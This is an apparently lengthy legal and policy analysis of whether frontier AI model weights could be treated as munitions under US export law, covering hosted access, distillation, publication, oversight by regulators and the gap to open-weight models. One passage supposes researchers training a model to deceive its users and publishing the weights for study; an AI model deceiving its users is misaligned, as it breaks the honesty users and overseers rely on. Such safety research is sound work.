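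State's best argument is that hosting a listed model is a defense service. eCFR's *Defense service* defines the term to include "the furnishing of assistance" to foreign persons in the "operation" or "use" of defense articles, in the United States or abroad. On a plain reading, a company that runs a listed model for a customer in Paris, or for a French student in Chicago, is helping a foreign person use a defense article.

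The developer could reply that the customer never uses the article. Suppose a laboratory in Ohio owns a listed sensor, tests a French winemaker's soil with it and emails her the results. It would be a stretch to say that the laboratory helped her use the sensor, since it used the sensor itself and sold her the results. But a chatbot customer has more control than the winemaker, and his role is closer to operating a machine by remote control. He decides what the model works on, and if the safeguards fail, he can direct it to break into a network.

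Both readings are reasonable. State would probably succeed if it wrote a regulation specifically covering hosted use of listed models, but it would have more trouble applying the existing definition, without warning, to a service that millions of foreigners already used.

If the developer's engineers train a French bank's staff to use the listed model or help them fine-tune it, they are almost certainly providing a defense service.

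A company usually needs a technical assistance agreement to provide a defense service, and State approves these for up to ten years. An agreement would be manageable for one French bank but impractical for two million French users, so State would have to write an exemption or approve whole groups of customers at once. State does something like this for the F-35 and some other joint weapons programs, where one long-term authorization can replace case-by-case licenses for eligible allies. Without such an arrangement, the developer would probably have to stop offering the model to the foreign public.

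### Barred countries, large contracts and close allies

Section 126.1 of the ITAR lists countries, including China, Iran and North Korea, that State generally refuses to license exports to and that most exemptions do not cover. If hosted access is a defense service, the developer would need to keep out customers from these countries even if State exempted everyone else. An address would not be enough to identify them. When someone releases technical data to a person, State counts every citizenship the recipient has ever held, although it is less clear that this test applies to services.

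The State Department would have to notify Congress of proposed licenses above certain values, and could not issue them until a review period ended. These notices are usually not public because they contain commercially sensitive information.

The value that triggers a notice is lower for "major defense equipment". An item qualifies if State has marked it as significant military equipment and it cost more than $50 million to develop or more than $200 million to produce. A frontier model would easily meet the cost test, so the lower value would apply if State put an asterisk, the list's mark for significant military equipment, next to the entry. A large foreign company's contract for hosted access could be big enough to need a notice if State regarded hosting as a defense service.

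Exporting weights would be easiest to Australia and the United Kingdom. Section 126.7 lets American companies send many defense articles to "authorized users" (approved companies and agencies) in the two countries without a license. The developer could use this exemption to put its weights in a data center near London, provided the subsidiary running it became an authorized user.

But the exemption leaves out some sensitive technologies, including items under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among governments to limit the spread of missiles. The State Department could leave out frontier weights too. The exemption would also do little for ordinary British customers, since a small business such as a bakery is not going to become an authorized user just to use a chatbot. Canada has a separate exemption with its own limits.

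### Models made from a listed model

A fine-tuned copy of the listed weights would almost certainly remain a munition. Most of its numbers would be identical or close to the original's, so State could apply its see-through rule. Rounding the numbers to make the file smaller would not change this. A British company that fine-tuned the weights under a license would need State's permission to send the result to Brazil.

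If the entry described a dangerous ability, the developer might be able to keep a copy of its model off the Munitions List by training that ability out and arguing that the copy no longer fit the entry. The State Department would want to know how easily a customer could train the ability back in. If the entry instead used a threshold for training computation, further training could not bring the model below it.

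Developers can merge two models of the same shape by averaging their weights. If someone averages a listed model with an unlisted one, the result contains almost none of the original weight values but may keep much of the listed model's ability. The see-through rule, however, assumes that the original part remains inside the finished product. State would probably still treat the merged weights as incorporating the listed ones, because otherwise a foreign licensee could escape the controls by mixing in a small amount of another model.

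Distillation, in which a new model is trained on a listed model's answers, would be the hardest for State to control. The new model contains none of the listed model's weights, so the see-through rule would not apply. Unless the new model itself met the Munitions List entry, State would have to rely on how its developer obtained the answers.

Suppose State treated the answers as the product of a defense service. This might still not be enough. Clifford Chance's *DDTC Addresses US Persons Providing Defense Services Abroad* (2020) reports DDTC's position that an American engineer who helps to design a defense article overseas does not bring that article under the ITAR, even if the help is a defense service. By the same logic, a French model would not become subject to the ITAR merely because a listed American model had helped to train it. (State can restrict what foreigners do with items they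 make from licensed technical data, but it does so through the terms of the license, and a company that distills a model in secret has no license.)

Distillation could be a serious gap, because Park and Shih expect Chinese companies to keep distilling widely available models with some success, and they argue that skill at hacking comes with skill at coding. BIS partly closed the same gap in 4E091 by counting the computation used to generate synthetic training data, and State could copy that method.

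The list also covers foreign products, so a foreign model that met the entry's criteria would be a defense article while it was in the United States. An American cloud company with a Chinese model on its servers might need a license to send the model abroad, unless earlier publication had put the model in the public domain.

### When training produces a munition

Weights change at every step of training, and developers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. At some point, one of these copies would become a munition. State's rules cover unfinished products once they are "clearly identifiable" as defense articles by their material, geometry, function or similar features. State wrote this with metal forgings and castings in mind. An inspector can look at a half-finished part and see what it will become, but nobody can tell that by looking at a trillion numbers. Testing a checkpoint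 might reveal something about its function.

A computing threshold would give a fairly clear date on which the weights became a munition. Suppose the entry used 10^26 operations, as 4E091 did, and the developer planned to use 2 × 10^26 over 100 days at a steady rate. The weights would cross the threshold on day 50. State could still argue that the checkpoint from day 45 was an unfinished munition, but the developer would have a good answer, since many models finish training with that much computing and are not munitions.

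An entry based on what a model can do would be harder to apply. The developer would have to test for the listed ability throughout training and restrict access to the weights once a checkpoint showed it. Foreign engineers without licenses might then have to stop working on the run partway through. The only practical solution would be to get them licenses before training began.

A developer might need licenses before it trains a model. The State Department defines development to include design research and design concepts, so the plans for a model that is likely to qualify for the Munitions List could already be technical data. It is hard to say how high that likelihood must be, because developers cannot always predict what a model will be able to do.

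### Compared with 4E091

The differences are largest for employees and for servers abroad.

| Burden | Commerce's 4E091 | Munitions listing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registration | None | Annual, even without exports |
| An American developer's foreign employees | No license for most permanent regular employees | License for each person; policy of denial for Chinese nationals |
| Training code and methods | Not covered | Probably covered as technical data |
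| Developer's own data center in Ireland | No license, if it met the security standards | License required |
| Encrypted backup in Ireland | Not an export | Not an export, if the weights count as technical data |
| Hosted access for foreigners | No new restrictions | Unsettled; may be a defense service |
| Distilled models | Covered in some cases, through the synthetic data rule | Probably covered only if they meet the entry themselves |

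4E091 was stricter than the ITAR in one respect, because it set detailed security standards for weights stored abroad. The ITAR have no comparable list, but State could attach similar conditions to individual licenses. Neither set of rules has such standards for the copies a developer keeps in the United States, although hackers can attack those just as easily.

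## Whether munitions control amounts to military secrecy

A company that needs licenses for its own engineers starts to look like a weapons laboratory, so it is natural to worry that a munitions listing would turn frontier AI into a secret military program. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A listing would control the weights and much of the know-how behind them.
2. A developer cannot show controlled material to foreigners, or publish it, without the government's approval.
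3. People outside the company would therefore lose sight of its work.
4. Frontier AI development would in effect become secret military work.

The argument that munitions control amounts to military secrecy is only partly right. A listing would control a good deal of know-how, and the developer would need approval to show it to foreigners. But it is disputed whether an American needs approval to publish it, and most American overseers could still see whatever they see now. The ITAR does not make a company's work secret or require the company to sell to the military.

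### Four kinds of restriction

People who make this argument often run together four legal categories.

| Category | How material gets into it | Who may see it | Would a munitions listing be enough? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Export-controlled | It fits an entry on a control list | Any US person; foreign persons with a license or exemption | Yes |
| Controlled unclassified information | A law or policy protects it, and the government holds it or someone holds it on the government's behalf | People with a lawful government purpose | Only for those copies |
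| Classified | An authorized official marks it secret | People with a clearance and a need to know | No |
| Made under a defense contract | The developer signs the contract | Depends on the contract, which may forbid public release without approval | No |

An item can be export-controlled, classified and made under a defense contract all at once, as the drawings for a new fighter probably are. The maintenance manual for an old cargo plane may be only export-controlled.

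The State Department uses one form for applications to export unclassified technical data and another for classified data, according to eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles*. The classified application should list the security clearance code of every American company involved, and a foreign government official has to sign a certificate about the use and transfer of the material. Most technical data is unclassified, and eCFR's *Technical data* lists classified information as one of four kinds, which would be unnecessary if all technical data were classified.

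Americans can share unclassified technical data with one another freely, as far as the ITAR are concerned. The State Department's *22 CFR Part 120* provides that sending it to a US person in the United States, from anyone else in the United States, is not an export. An engineer could show her American neighbor the training recipe for a listed model over the garden fence, and neither of them would need a license, a clearance or a good reason. (Her employer would probably fire her, but for giving away trade secrets.)

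State also may not withhold from the public the types and quantities of defense articles it licenses for export, or the destination countries, unless it determines that releasing this information would be contrary to the national interest. The public might therefore learn that State had licensed the export of a copy of a model's weights to Japan, but not how the model worked.

### How much know-how a listing would control

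The ITAR do not define "required", the word that largely determines how much of a lab's know-how counts as technical data. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms* (2015) proposed a definition that would have covered only information "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled performance or function. It would also have excluded information that a company developed knowing it was for both a defense article and an ordinary product.

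That release would matter greatly to a lab that uses the same training methods for listed and unlisted models. The proposed definition would probably have left most of this shared work outside the ITAR and controlled only the techniques that gave the listed model its dangerous ability. State did not adopt the definition, so it could still take a much broader view. The first step of the secrecy argument is therefore true, but State could greatly reduce its importance by defining one word.

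### Does publication need approval?

The ITAR exclude information in the public domain, but it is disputed whether a company can put its own technical data there just by publishing it.

Suppose an American engineer wants to present the training recipe for a listed model at an open conference in Seattle. The ITAR lists eight routes into the public domain, including open conferences, and only the route for public release in any form requires the government's approval. Read this way, the list allows her to give the talk without approval. On the State Department's reading, she would be releasing technical data to every foreigner in the audience, so she needs approval first.

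State tried to settle the matter in 2015 by proposing a paragraph that required approval before anyone released technical data to the public, whether in a journal, at a trade show or on the internet. The approval could come from State, the Defense Department's security review office, a government contracting authority or another authorized official. State maintained that these requirements "are not new" and that it was only making them explicit.

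The same proposal would have made it a violation to pass on technical data while knowing that someone had published it without approval. A reader who did not know this could have shared the data without violating the rule. If State had told him, sharing it after that would have been a violation.

State never adopted the paragraph on approval, and the current definition of public domain does not include it. The engineer seems to have the better reading of the text, since the definition would not need to list approved release as a separate route if every route needed approval. But State's concern is also reasonable. If publication always ended ITAR control, anyone could free a missile drawing by leaving a copy in a public library. Few engineers will want to test the question, because a willful violation can mean 20 years in prison.

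In 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the White House that using the ITAR to require licenses for publishing privately developed cryptographic research was unconstitutional. The State Department still demanded a license for Daniel Bernstein's academic paper in the 1990s.

Commerce's exclusion is easier to use because the routes listed in eCFR's *Published* are only examples. The Harvard Law Review essay on Anthropic's models says this exclusion codifies First Amendment values of free access to information. The 2015 proposal would have moved the ITAR in the same direction by adding public websites and drafts sent to co-authors, editors and peer reviewers as routes, but State did not adopt those changes either. A lab that emails a draft containing technical data to a reviewer in Toronto should therefore assume it is exporting.

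### Research at universities

The ITAR also treat the results of fundamental research as public. Fundamental research is basic or applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. But this provision covers only research at accredited universities and colleges in the United States, so an AI company could not use it for its own research, even if it published the results openly.

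A US university could easily lose the fundamental research exclusion. If a developer lets a professor there study a listed model's weights, and she agrees that the developer can remove anything sensitive from her paper, her project probably no longer counts as fundamental research. Even without that restriction, the exclusion would cover only the findings she meant to publish, not the weights she studied.

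Her assistants might be a bigger problem. A university can disclose unclassified technical data to a foreign employee without a license if the employee works full-time as regular staff, has a permanent home in the United States throughout the job and is not a national of a barred country. The university must also warn the employee in writing not to pass the data to other foreigners. This exemption could cover a French staff scientist, but probably not a French graduate student, and graduate students do much of the work in American laboratories.

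### The gun files

The longest legal fight over putting controlled files online is about guns. In 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted plans for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that anyone with a 3D printer could make. State told the company to take the files down while the department decided whether they were technical data. The company sued in 2015, about a month before State published its proposal on prior approval.

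The courts never decided whether State could require a license. In 2016 an appeals court declined to suspend the controls during the lawsuit, mainly because it thought the risk to national security outweighed the temporary harm to the company. In 2018 the Trump administration settled and agreed to allow the files to be published, and several states sued to stop it. The government eventually moved most ordinary guns to Commerce's list. Commerce excludes published material from its controls, but it made an exception for some files that can go straight into a 3D printer to make a gun, which stay controlled even after someone posts them online.

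A file can remain under export control even after it moves to Commerce's jurisdiction or is published. If Congress or the agencies wanted to cover open weights, they could copy the provision on gun files without adding the weights to the munitions list.

New Jersey meanwhile made it a crime to distribute such files to people in the state who are not licensed gun manufacturers. Defense Distributed challenged that law too, and lost. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) wrote for a unanimous panel of the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware. The panel held that the First Amendment covers some computer code, but not "purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent."

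The company had argued that all code is speech. Krause answered that robbing a bank might be the best way to teach someone how to do it, but nobody has a First Amendment right to rob a bank. She thought the files might be more like aeronautical charts, which courts have treated as technical tools, than like a book about mushrooms, which they have treated as expression.

A court following this decision would look at the technical nature of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it communicates. The panel did not apply these factors to the gun files because the company had not explained what most of them were or did. The trial judge had invited the company to add those details, but it declined. The ruling rejects the idea that all code is speech, but it does not establish that gun files, or any other particular files, fall outside the First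 Amendment.

Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The Court's online docket, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), shows that New Jersey waived its right to respond, the Court then requested a response, and the state filed one on November 25. The request suggests that at least one justice wanted to consider the petition further, but the Court still denies most petitions in which it requests a response.

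### Open weights and safety papers

Most of the Third Circuit's factors count against weights. People who download weights nearly always run them on a computer, so the communication is mostly between a file and a machine. The purpose of weights is to perform tasks, and nobody learns an idea by reading them.

A researcher who posts weights for other researchers has a better case. Suppose a team trains a model to deceive its users, writes a paper about how the deception works inside the model, and posts the weights so that others can check the result. The weights are part of a scientific exchange, and the team could explain in its complaint what they convey and to whom, which Defense Distributed failed to do. But anyone who downloads the weights can also use them to run a deceptive model.

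An older ruling from the Second Circuit in New York, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), might help such a team. As Krause recounts it, the case concerned a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs. The judges presumed that the First Amendment protects both source code and object code when one programmer communicates with another, so a developer in that circuit would not lose just because weights are hard to read. But they still upheld the law against the program, because the law applied to what the program could make a computer do. The government would surely make the same argument about weights that can break into a network.

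A lab that wants to publish the weights of a model on the Munitions List would probably lose a First Amendment challenge, at least in the Third Circuit. The Ninth Circuit, where most of the leading labs are, has no binding decision on this question, and the Sixth Circuit's *Junger* decision concerns only source code.

Safety papers have a much stronger claim to First Amendment protection because they are written in English. Requiring a scientist to get approval before publishing her findings is close to the kind of prior restraint that courts most dislike, and the Third Circuit's doubts about functional code do not apply to prose. The government would have the best chance of defending a restriction on a narrow category, such as step-by-step instructions for removing a listed model's safeguards.

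Most of what safety papers contain would not need this protection because it is not technical data. A finding that a model lied in 12% of test conversations does not tell anyone how to build or run it. But technical data includes information required for *testing* a defense article. A detailed method for drawing out a listed model's hacking ability might qualify, and other researchers need the method to repeat the experiment. Labs could respond by publishing the finding without the method. The public would still hear about the danger but would have to trust the lab's account of it.

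### Who could still check a listed model

The effect on oversight depends mainly on whether the person examining the model is American. Suppose a developer wants, or is required, to tell five different audiences about a model on the Munitions List.

The first document is a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities and safety tests. Foreigners will read it, so any technical data in it needs approval. Most of a typical card probably contains none, because the definition excludes "general system descriptions" and basic marketing information about what a product does. Developers could mostly publish test scores, descriptions of safeguards and accounts of the model's misbehavior without approval. They would need approval to include a working attack on a bank's software or detailed instructions for getting the best hacking performance from the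 model.

If in doubt, the developer could ask a responsible federal agency to approve the card for public release. Once the card is approved, the developer can publish it everywhere, including in China, because such approval is the only general exemption for technical data that also covers barred countries. But officials could delay the card or ask for changes, perhaps including some that have more to do with embarrassment than with security. A developer about to release a new model might prefer to cut the doubtful pages.

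A test by the UK AI Security Institute is a harder case, because the institute is part of a foreign government and therefore a foreign person. If its researchers only send questions to the hosted model, whether the developer needs authorization depends on whether hosting is a defense service. But evaluators often want more, such as a version with fewer safeguards and help from the developer's engineers. That help would almost certainly be a defense service and need authorization.

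The institute might still be better placed under the ITAR than it was in June 2026, when Commerce's letter cut it off along with everyone else. The license exemption for Australia and the United Kingdom, in eCFR's *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation*, also covers defense services. The State Department revised the exemption in December 2025, and Mondaq's *Export Control Exemptions Facilitate US Defense and Sensitive Technology Trade* reports that one of the main changes was to add British and Australian government departments and agencies as authorized recipients. The institute is part of a British government department, so it could plausibly qualify unless State excluded frontier weights from the exemption.

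Even then, releasing technical data to an institute researcher who is also, say, an Indian citizen would count as a reexport to India and need its own authorization or exemption. The institute would also have to keep technical data out of its published reports. Testers in Japan, Singapore or the European Union could not use this exemption, so the developer would need State's approval to give them comparable help.

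A report to an American state regulator doesn't raise this problem. The ITAR define "U.S. person" to include federal, state and local government bodies, so a California developer can send technical data to a state agency without asking permission. The agency would have to keep the report away from foreign staff and off its website. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as enacted in 2025, already exempts reports of critical safety incidents from the state's public records law.

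The developer would have the most trouble with the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The EU AI Act requires developers to keep technical documentation and provide it on request, including the model's architecture and number of parameters, the design of the training process, and information about the data. For a listed model, much of this would probably be technical data. The Commission is a foreign person whether State regards it as a foreign government or an international organization, so the developer would need a license to answer the AI Office's questions.

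State might let developers give technical data to European regulators, since the United States has no obvious interest in seeing its companies fined. But State would gain some control over what those regulators learn, and a developer that disliked a question could blame Washington for the delay in answering it. The ITAR contain a standing determination that disclosures to foreign governments for regulatory purposes are in the national interest, but it applies to information State would otherwise have to keep confidential and does not let a company hand over its own technical data.

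Finally, suppose an employee believes her company has hidden a dangerous test result and wants to tell a congressional committee. The ITAR would not stop her. She is in the United States, the committee is part of the federal government, and the documents are unclassified, so neither she nor the committee's American staff would need a license or a clearance. A licensed foreign engineer could also tell the committee, because the rule covers transfers from any "person" in the United States.

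A disclosure to an American journalist in the United States is lawful under the ITAR for the same reason, but the journalist's newspaper would face the dispute over publication if it printed the technical details. The ITAR would not protect the employee's job in either case. California's SB 53 bars retaliation against certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks to a federal authority, but it is less clear that a congressional committee counts as one.

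Of the five, only the documents for the EU AI Office would almost certainly need a license. The British test would need a license or an exemption if it went beyond ordinary hosted access, and the system card would need approval for its most technical parts. The state regulator and Congress could receive everything. These requirements would meaningfully reduce oversight, but mostly oversight by foreigners.

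Legal caution could add to the secrecy. It can take an expert hours to decide whether information is controlled, as Just Security points out, so lawyers at a frontier lab might tell researchers to publish nothing technical about a listed model, since withholding a paper carries no risk of prison. A company that would rather not share its test results could also use the controls as a respectable excuse.

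### Would a listing trigger defense exemptions in AI laws?

Some AI laws exempt military systems, so a munitions label might seem to free a developer from them. Their wording mostly suggests otherwise.

The EU AI Act exempts AI systems that people sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes." This exemption depends on a system's purpose, not its classification under American law, so a model on the US Munitions List that helps a Belgian accountant with tax returns would not qualify. According to its introduction, the Act still covers systems with both military and civilian purposes.

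Under American munitions law, by contrast, a product's intended use does not by itself decide whether it is a munition. The United States could therefore correctly classify a model as a munition while the European Union correctly treats the same model as an ordinary commercial product.

A listing could still take a model out of the EU's reach in practice. The Act's duties apply to models on the European market, so they would largely stop applying if the developer stopped offering the model in Europe because it could not get licenses for customers there.

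California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in 4E091, and puts the heaviest duties on the largest companies. It has no exemption for munitions, but a developer may redact the safety documents it publishes to protect national security or to comply with federal law, and a listing would give it a good reason to do so. The developer would then have to describe and justify the redactions, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal agency.

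Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, similarly exempted some work under Defense Department contracts. In both states, a federal contract matters more than a munitions listing. The State Department's regulations support this, since they apply "in addition to" other laws and do not replace them. Congress could override state AI laws, but it would have to do so separately from a munitions listing.

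### What real secrecy would take

Classification is the most direct way to impose military secrecy on model weights. Under Executive Order 13526, an official can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced, and only if the official expects its release to damage national security. Weights that a private company trained with its own money on its own servers do not normally meet the first condition. The government could buy the model, commission a new version or take control of the project, and then classify what it had acquired. Adding weights to the munitions list would not by itself make them eligible for classification.

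A developer could also accept a classified contract. The company and the people on the project would need security clearances, and the work would take place in approved facilities under the Defense Department's industrial security rules. Even an unclassified defense contract can forbid the company to release information about the work without the contracting officer's consent. These restrictions come from the contract, so they can apply to a model that is on no control list. They normally cover only the contract work, so a lab could build a secret version of a model for an intelligence agency and still sell the public version.

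The government can order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret if publishing it would harm national security, even if the government paid for none of the research. An order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. Information under such an order is technical data by definition. AI companies can avoid these orders by never applying for patents and keeping their training methods as trade secrets, as many prefer to do anyway.

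Nuclear weapons are the main case in which American law treats private work as secret from the start. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about their design whether or not the government produced it, and the ITAR leave this "Restricted Data" to that law. If a model produced a new nuclear bomb design, the design could be Restricted Data even if the model was an ordinary commercial product. Congress would have to pass a new law to make frontier AI research secret in this way. That law would face a serious First Amendment challenge because, unlike the ITAR, it would stop American scientists from discussing their research with one another.

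## Arguments for and against treating frontier weights as munitions

Hardly anyone has publicly argued for a munitions listing. The clearest suggestion came in April 2026 from Park and Shih, who are investors at Forgepoint, not lawyers or officials. The firm is open about its military ties and looks for AI security startups, so it may gain if companies worry about AI hacking. Park and Shih thought Mythos might fall under the ITAR if it was as good as Anthropic claimed, but suspected the company of exaggerating. They cited tests by AISLE, a security startup, in which small existing models found many of the same flaws when pointed directly at the relevant code.

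No official or legal scholar seems to have publicly taken up the idea since then. People with similar worries have mostly asked for other controls, so the case for a listing relies heavily on their arguments for those controls.

### The case for a listing

The State Department requires a license to export a machine gun to France. Some AI models can do work that would take a skilled hacker days, but their developers can probably send the weights to an ordinary French company without a license.

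*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Michael Aaron Cody, 2026) describes a test in which Britain's AI Security Institute had models attempt a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in one of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, did so more often. Similar capabilities may follow in biology. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that in the summer of 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed that their models frequently knew more biology than human experts.

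Supporters can also argue that failing to list a dangerous model is harder to undo than listing a model unnecessarily. An unnecessary listing costs a developer some sales, but, as Hoefer (2026) writes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, "you can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated." If the government waits for proof that a model is uniquely dangerous, the model may already have spread by the time the proof arrives.

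The last argument for the move is procedural. Commerce improvised in June 2026, and Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes Rozenshtein's complaint that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent standard for using it. The State Department already has public regulations, license forms, exemptions for close allies and decades of practice, and weapons companies know how its system works, though they may not like it.

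### Would a listing stop the theft of weights?

The best argument for control is that leaks are irreversible, but this supports security rules much better than it supports a munitions listing. An export license requirement would not stop a foreign intelligence service from breaking into a US data center and stealing weights. Developers of closed models also already have good commercial reasons not to give their weights to strangers.

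A listing would therefore mostly govern a developer's voluntary transfers to its own foreign data centers, partners and employees. These transfers carry some risk, since each extra copy is another that could be stolen. But the government could address theft more directly by requiring developers to protect the copies they have. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's legislative proposals, proposes requiring frontier developers to secure their whole development environment against both outsiders and insiders, and to test their defenses regularly. In June 2026, President Trump directed defense and intelligence agencies to work with industry on securing data centers and advanced AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

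Mistaken listings are also slow to reverse. Congress put commercial satellites on the munitions list in under a year, but getting most of them off took more than 15 years.

The State Department's procedures are also less settled for AI models than for machine guns. The department has not explained whether weights are technical data or whether hosting a listed model is a defense service, and a developer's business could depend on the answers.

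Export controls are also designed to stop foreign users. Under a munitions listing, an American criminal in Ohio could still use the model, and the ITAR would not stop the developer from giving him the weights. This makes sense for a law meant to deny weapons to foreign armies, but leaves a serious gap if the worry is ransomware or a homemade virus.

### The case against a listing

Opponents can easily argue that a munitions listing would burden labs' staff and customers. The State Department would license foreign engineers one at a time and generally refuse Chinese nationals. Just Security argues that labs can manage the risk from foreign researchers by vetting people according to the access they have. This is a good response to calls to exclude all foreigners, but vetting wouldn't remove the burden of a munitions listing, because State would still require a license for a French engineer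 who had passed every check.

Foreign customers could turn to other suppliers, and American satellite makers lost some business to "ITAR-free" competitors after 1999. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) warns that broad or unpredictable limits on American AI may push allies to build their own systems or deepen ties with China. It also expresses doubt that Europe would be happier depending on China, so some customers might object but keep buying from American companies. Most foreign customers only have hosted access, so they would lose nothing if the listing covered only weights.

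Another objection is that the State Department wrote its rules for items with one main purpose, such as missiles. SIPRI concludes that controls cannot cover every transfer of widely useful models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade. State dealt with this problem for underwater drones by exempting certain civilian work, but it would have trouble writing exemptions for everything people do with a chatbot.

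A failed attempt to control hacking tools is perhaps a closer precedent than the drones. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement among about 40 countries, added controls on "intrusion software". The definitions also covered penetration testing, in which security staff attack their own systems to find weaknesses. As Cody recounts, researchers and companies objected so strongly that Commerce withdrew its proposed rule implementing the controls. A Munitions List entry for models that are good at finding flaws would have the same problem, since attackers and defenders look for the same flaws.

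### Could the government misuse a listing?

The worry about political misuse has become more concrete since February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The government had historically reserved this label for companies beholden to Beijing or Moscow. According to HSF Kramer, the designation was a response to Anthropic's attempts to limit how the government could use its models. In June, Commerce restricted Anthropic's two newest models but not GPT-5.5.

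Cody thinks the administration was targeting Anthropic. The sequence is suspicious, but it isn't proof, because Mythos did better than GPT-5.5 on at least one hacking test. Officials also reportedly asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. (OpenAI got a request, though, and Anthropic got an order.)

Supporters of a listing can fairly reply that a public regulation with a general threshold is harder to aim at one company than a private letter is. But Category XXI would let one official list a single model, and even under a general entry, State could approve one developer's licenses and delay another's. Any listing also requires the agreement of the Defense Department, which fell out with Anthropic.

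### How far behind are open-weight models?

The most important argument against control is that foreigners who can't get an American model will download another one. The strength of this argument depends on how good the other model is.

| Source | What it measured | How far open models trail closed ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | Overall ability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
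| AISI | Hacking ability | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |

The overall figure comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index. The gap on that index averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The second row comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models released earlier. The October figure is from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The hacking estimates agree reasonably well and suggest that open models lag slightly more in hacking than in general.

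AISI compared release dates, which probably understates the lead. A developer has a working model for some time before releasing it. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview to selected partners in April but released nothing similar to the public until June. A spy who stole a model during those two months would gain more than the table suggests.

The gap of about six months between closed models and similar free ones greatly reduces what a listing could achieve. If a listing stops a foreign criminal gang from obtaining a closed model's weights on the day of its release, the gang can download something similar for free about six months later. If the weights would otherwise have leaked in the fifth month, the listing delays the gang by about a month.

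State also moves slowly by comparison. If it gave about eight months' notice of a new entry, as it did for its 2025 revision, an open model would probably match the best closed model from the time of the notice before the entry took effect. State could skip the notice, but it would still need to raise the threshold about twice a year to avoid controlling models that anyone could download. Each increase would take some models off the list, so State would have to notify Congress 30 days ahead, unless the entry had a moving threshold like the one in Commerce's 4E091.

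For the Chinese government, the gap may be even shorter. Several of the best open models come from Chinese companies, and the government can presumably also use those companies' unreleased models.

Many users have switched to Chinese open-weight models. Lawfare reports that in late 2024 these models accounted for less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different companies' models. In 2026 they reached roughly 61% of usage among the top models. The figures show that switching is easy, but they are weaker evidence of widespread switching than they look. They leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and many of OpenRouter's users may simply want something cheap.

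Good open models could also become scarce. Moonshot, a Chinese company, announced its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026 and released the weights on July 27 (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). Three days before the release, Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that President Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability" in a July speech. Webster thinks China has not yet decided how to balance them. If China stopped publishing its best weights, criminals and small countries would fall further behind, and a listing would be more useful against them, though no more useful against the Chinese military.

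### Why a few months can still matter

Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* states its conclusion from these figures in its title. It reports that the Five Eyes countries' cyber security agencies issued a joint warning about AI-enabled attacks, and reads this as a sign that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep hacking ability away from malicious users.

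This goes a bit too far, because defenders can do a lot in six months. If a hospital's software supplier gets the best closed model half a year before attackers have an equivalent, it can find and fix many of the flaws the attackers would have found. Cody reports that Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing had identified over 10,000 serious vulnerabilities before the June shutdown. According to The Decoder, AISI has warned that a shorter gap leaves defenders less time to prepare.

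The lead helps only if people install the fixes. Programmers often publish the code for a fix before the updated program reaches users, and an attacker can study that code to find the flaw. Epoch AI tested this with the Firefox web browser. GLM 5.3, an open model, turned published fixes into working attacks on six releases before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click. An attacker therefore does not always need the best model if defenders are slow enough.

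Some defenders are very slow to update software. Park and Shih note that Glasswing's named partners mostly make operating systems, cloud services and networking equipment. Power grids, railways and hospitals run on older software from other suppliers, many of which take years to update it. Anthropic had also given access to more than 40 unnamed organizations, which may have included some of these.

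A munitions listing could easily waste defenders' lead over attackers. Anthropic would presumably never have published these weights, so listing them would give defenders more time only if it prevented a leak. If the listing also covered hosted access, a volunteer in Finland who maintains a widely used program might need the State Department's permission to search it for flaws with the best American model, while an attacker in Russia could search it with an open model without anyone's permission.

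### Khawam's chokepoints

Khawam takes a position between the two sides. He argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at earlier chokepoints, where a small number of companies hold something that others need.

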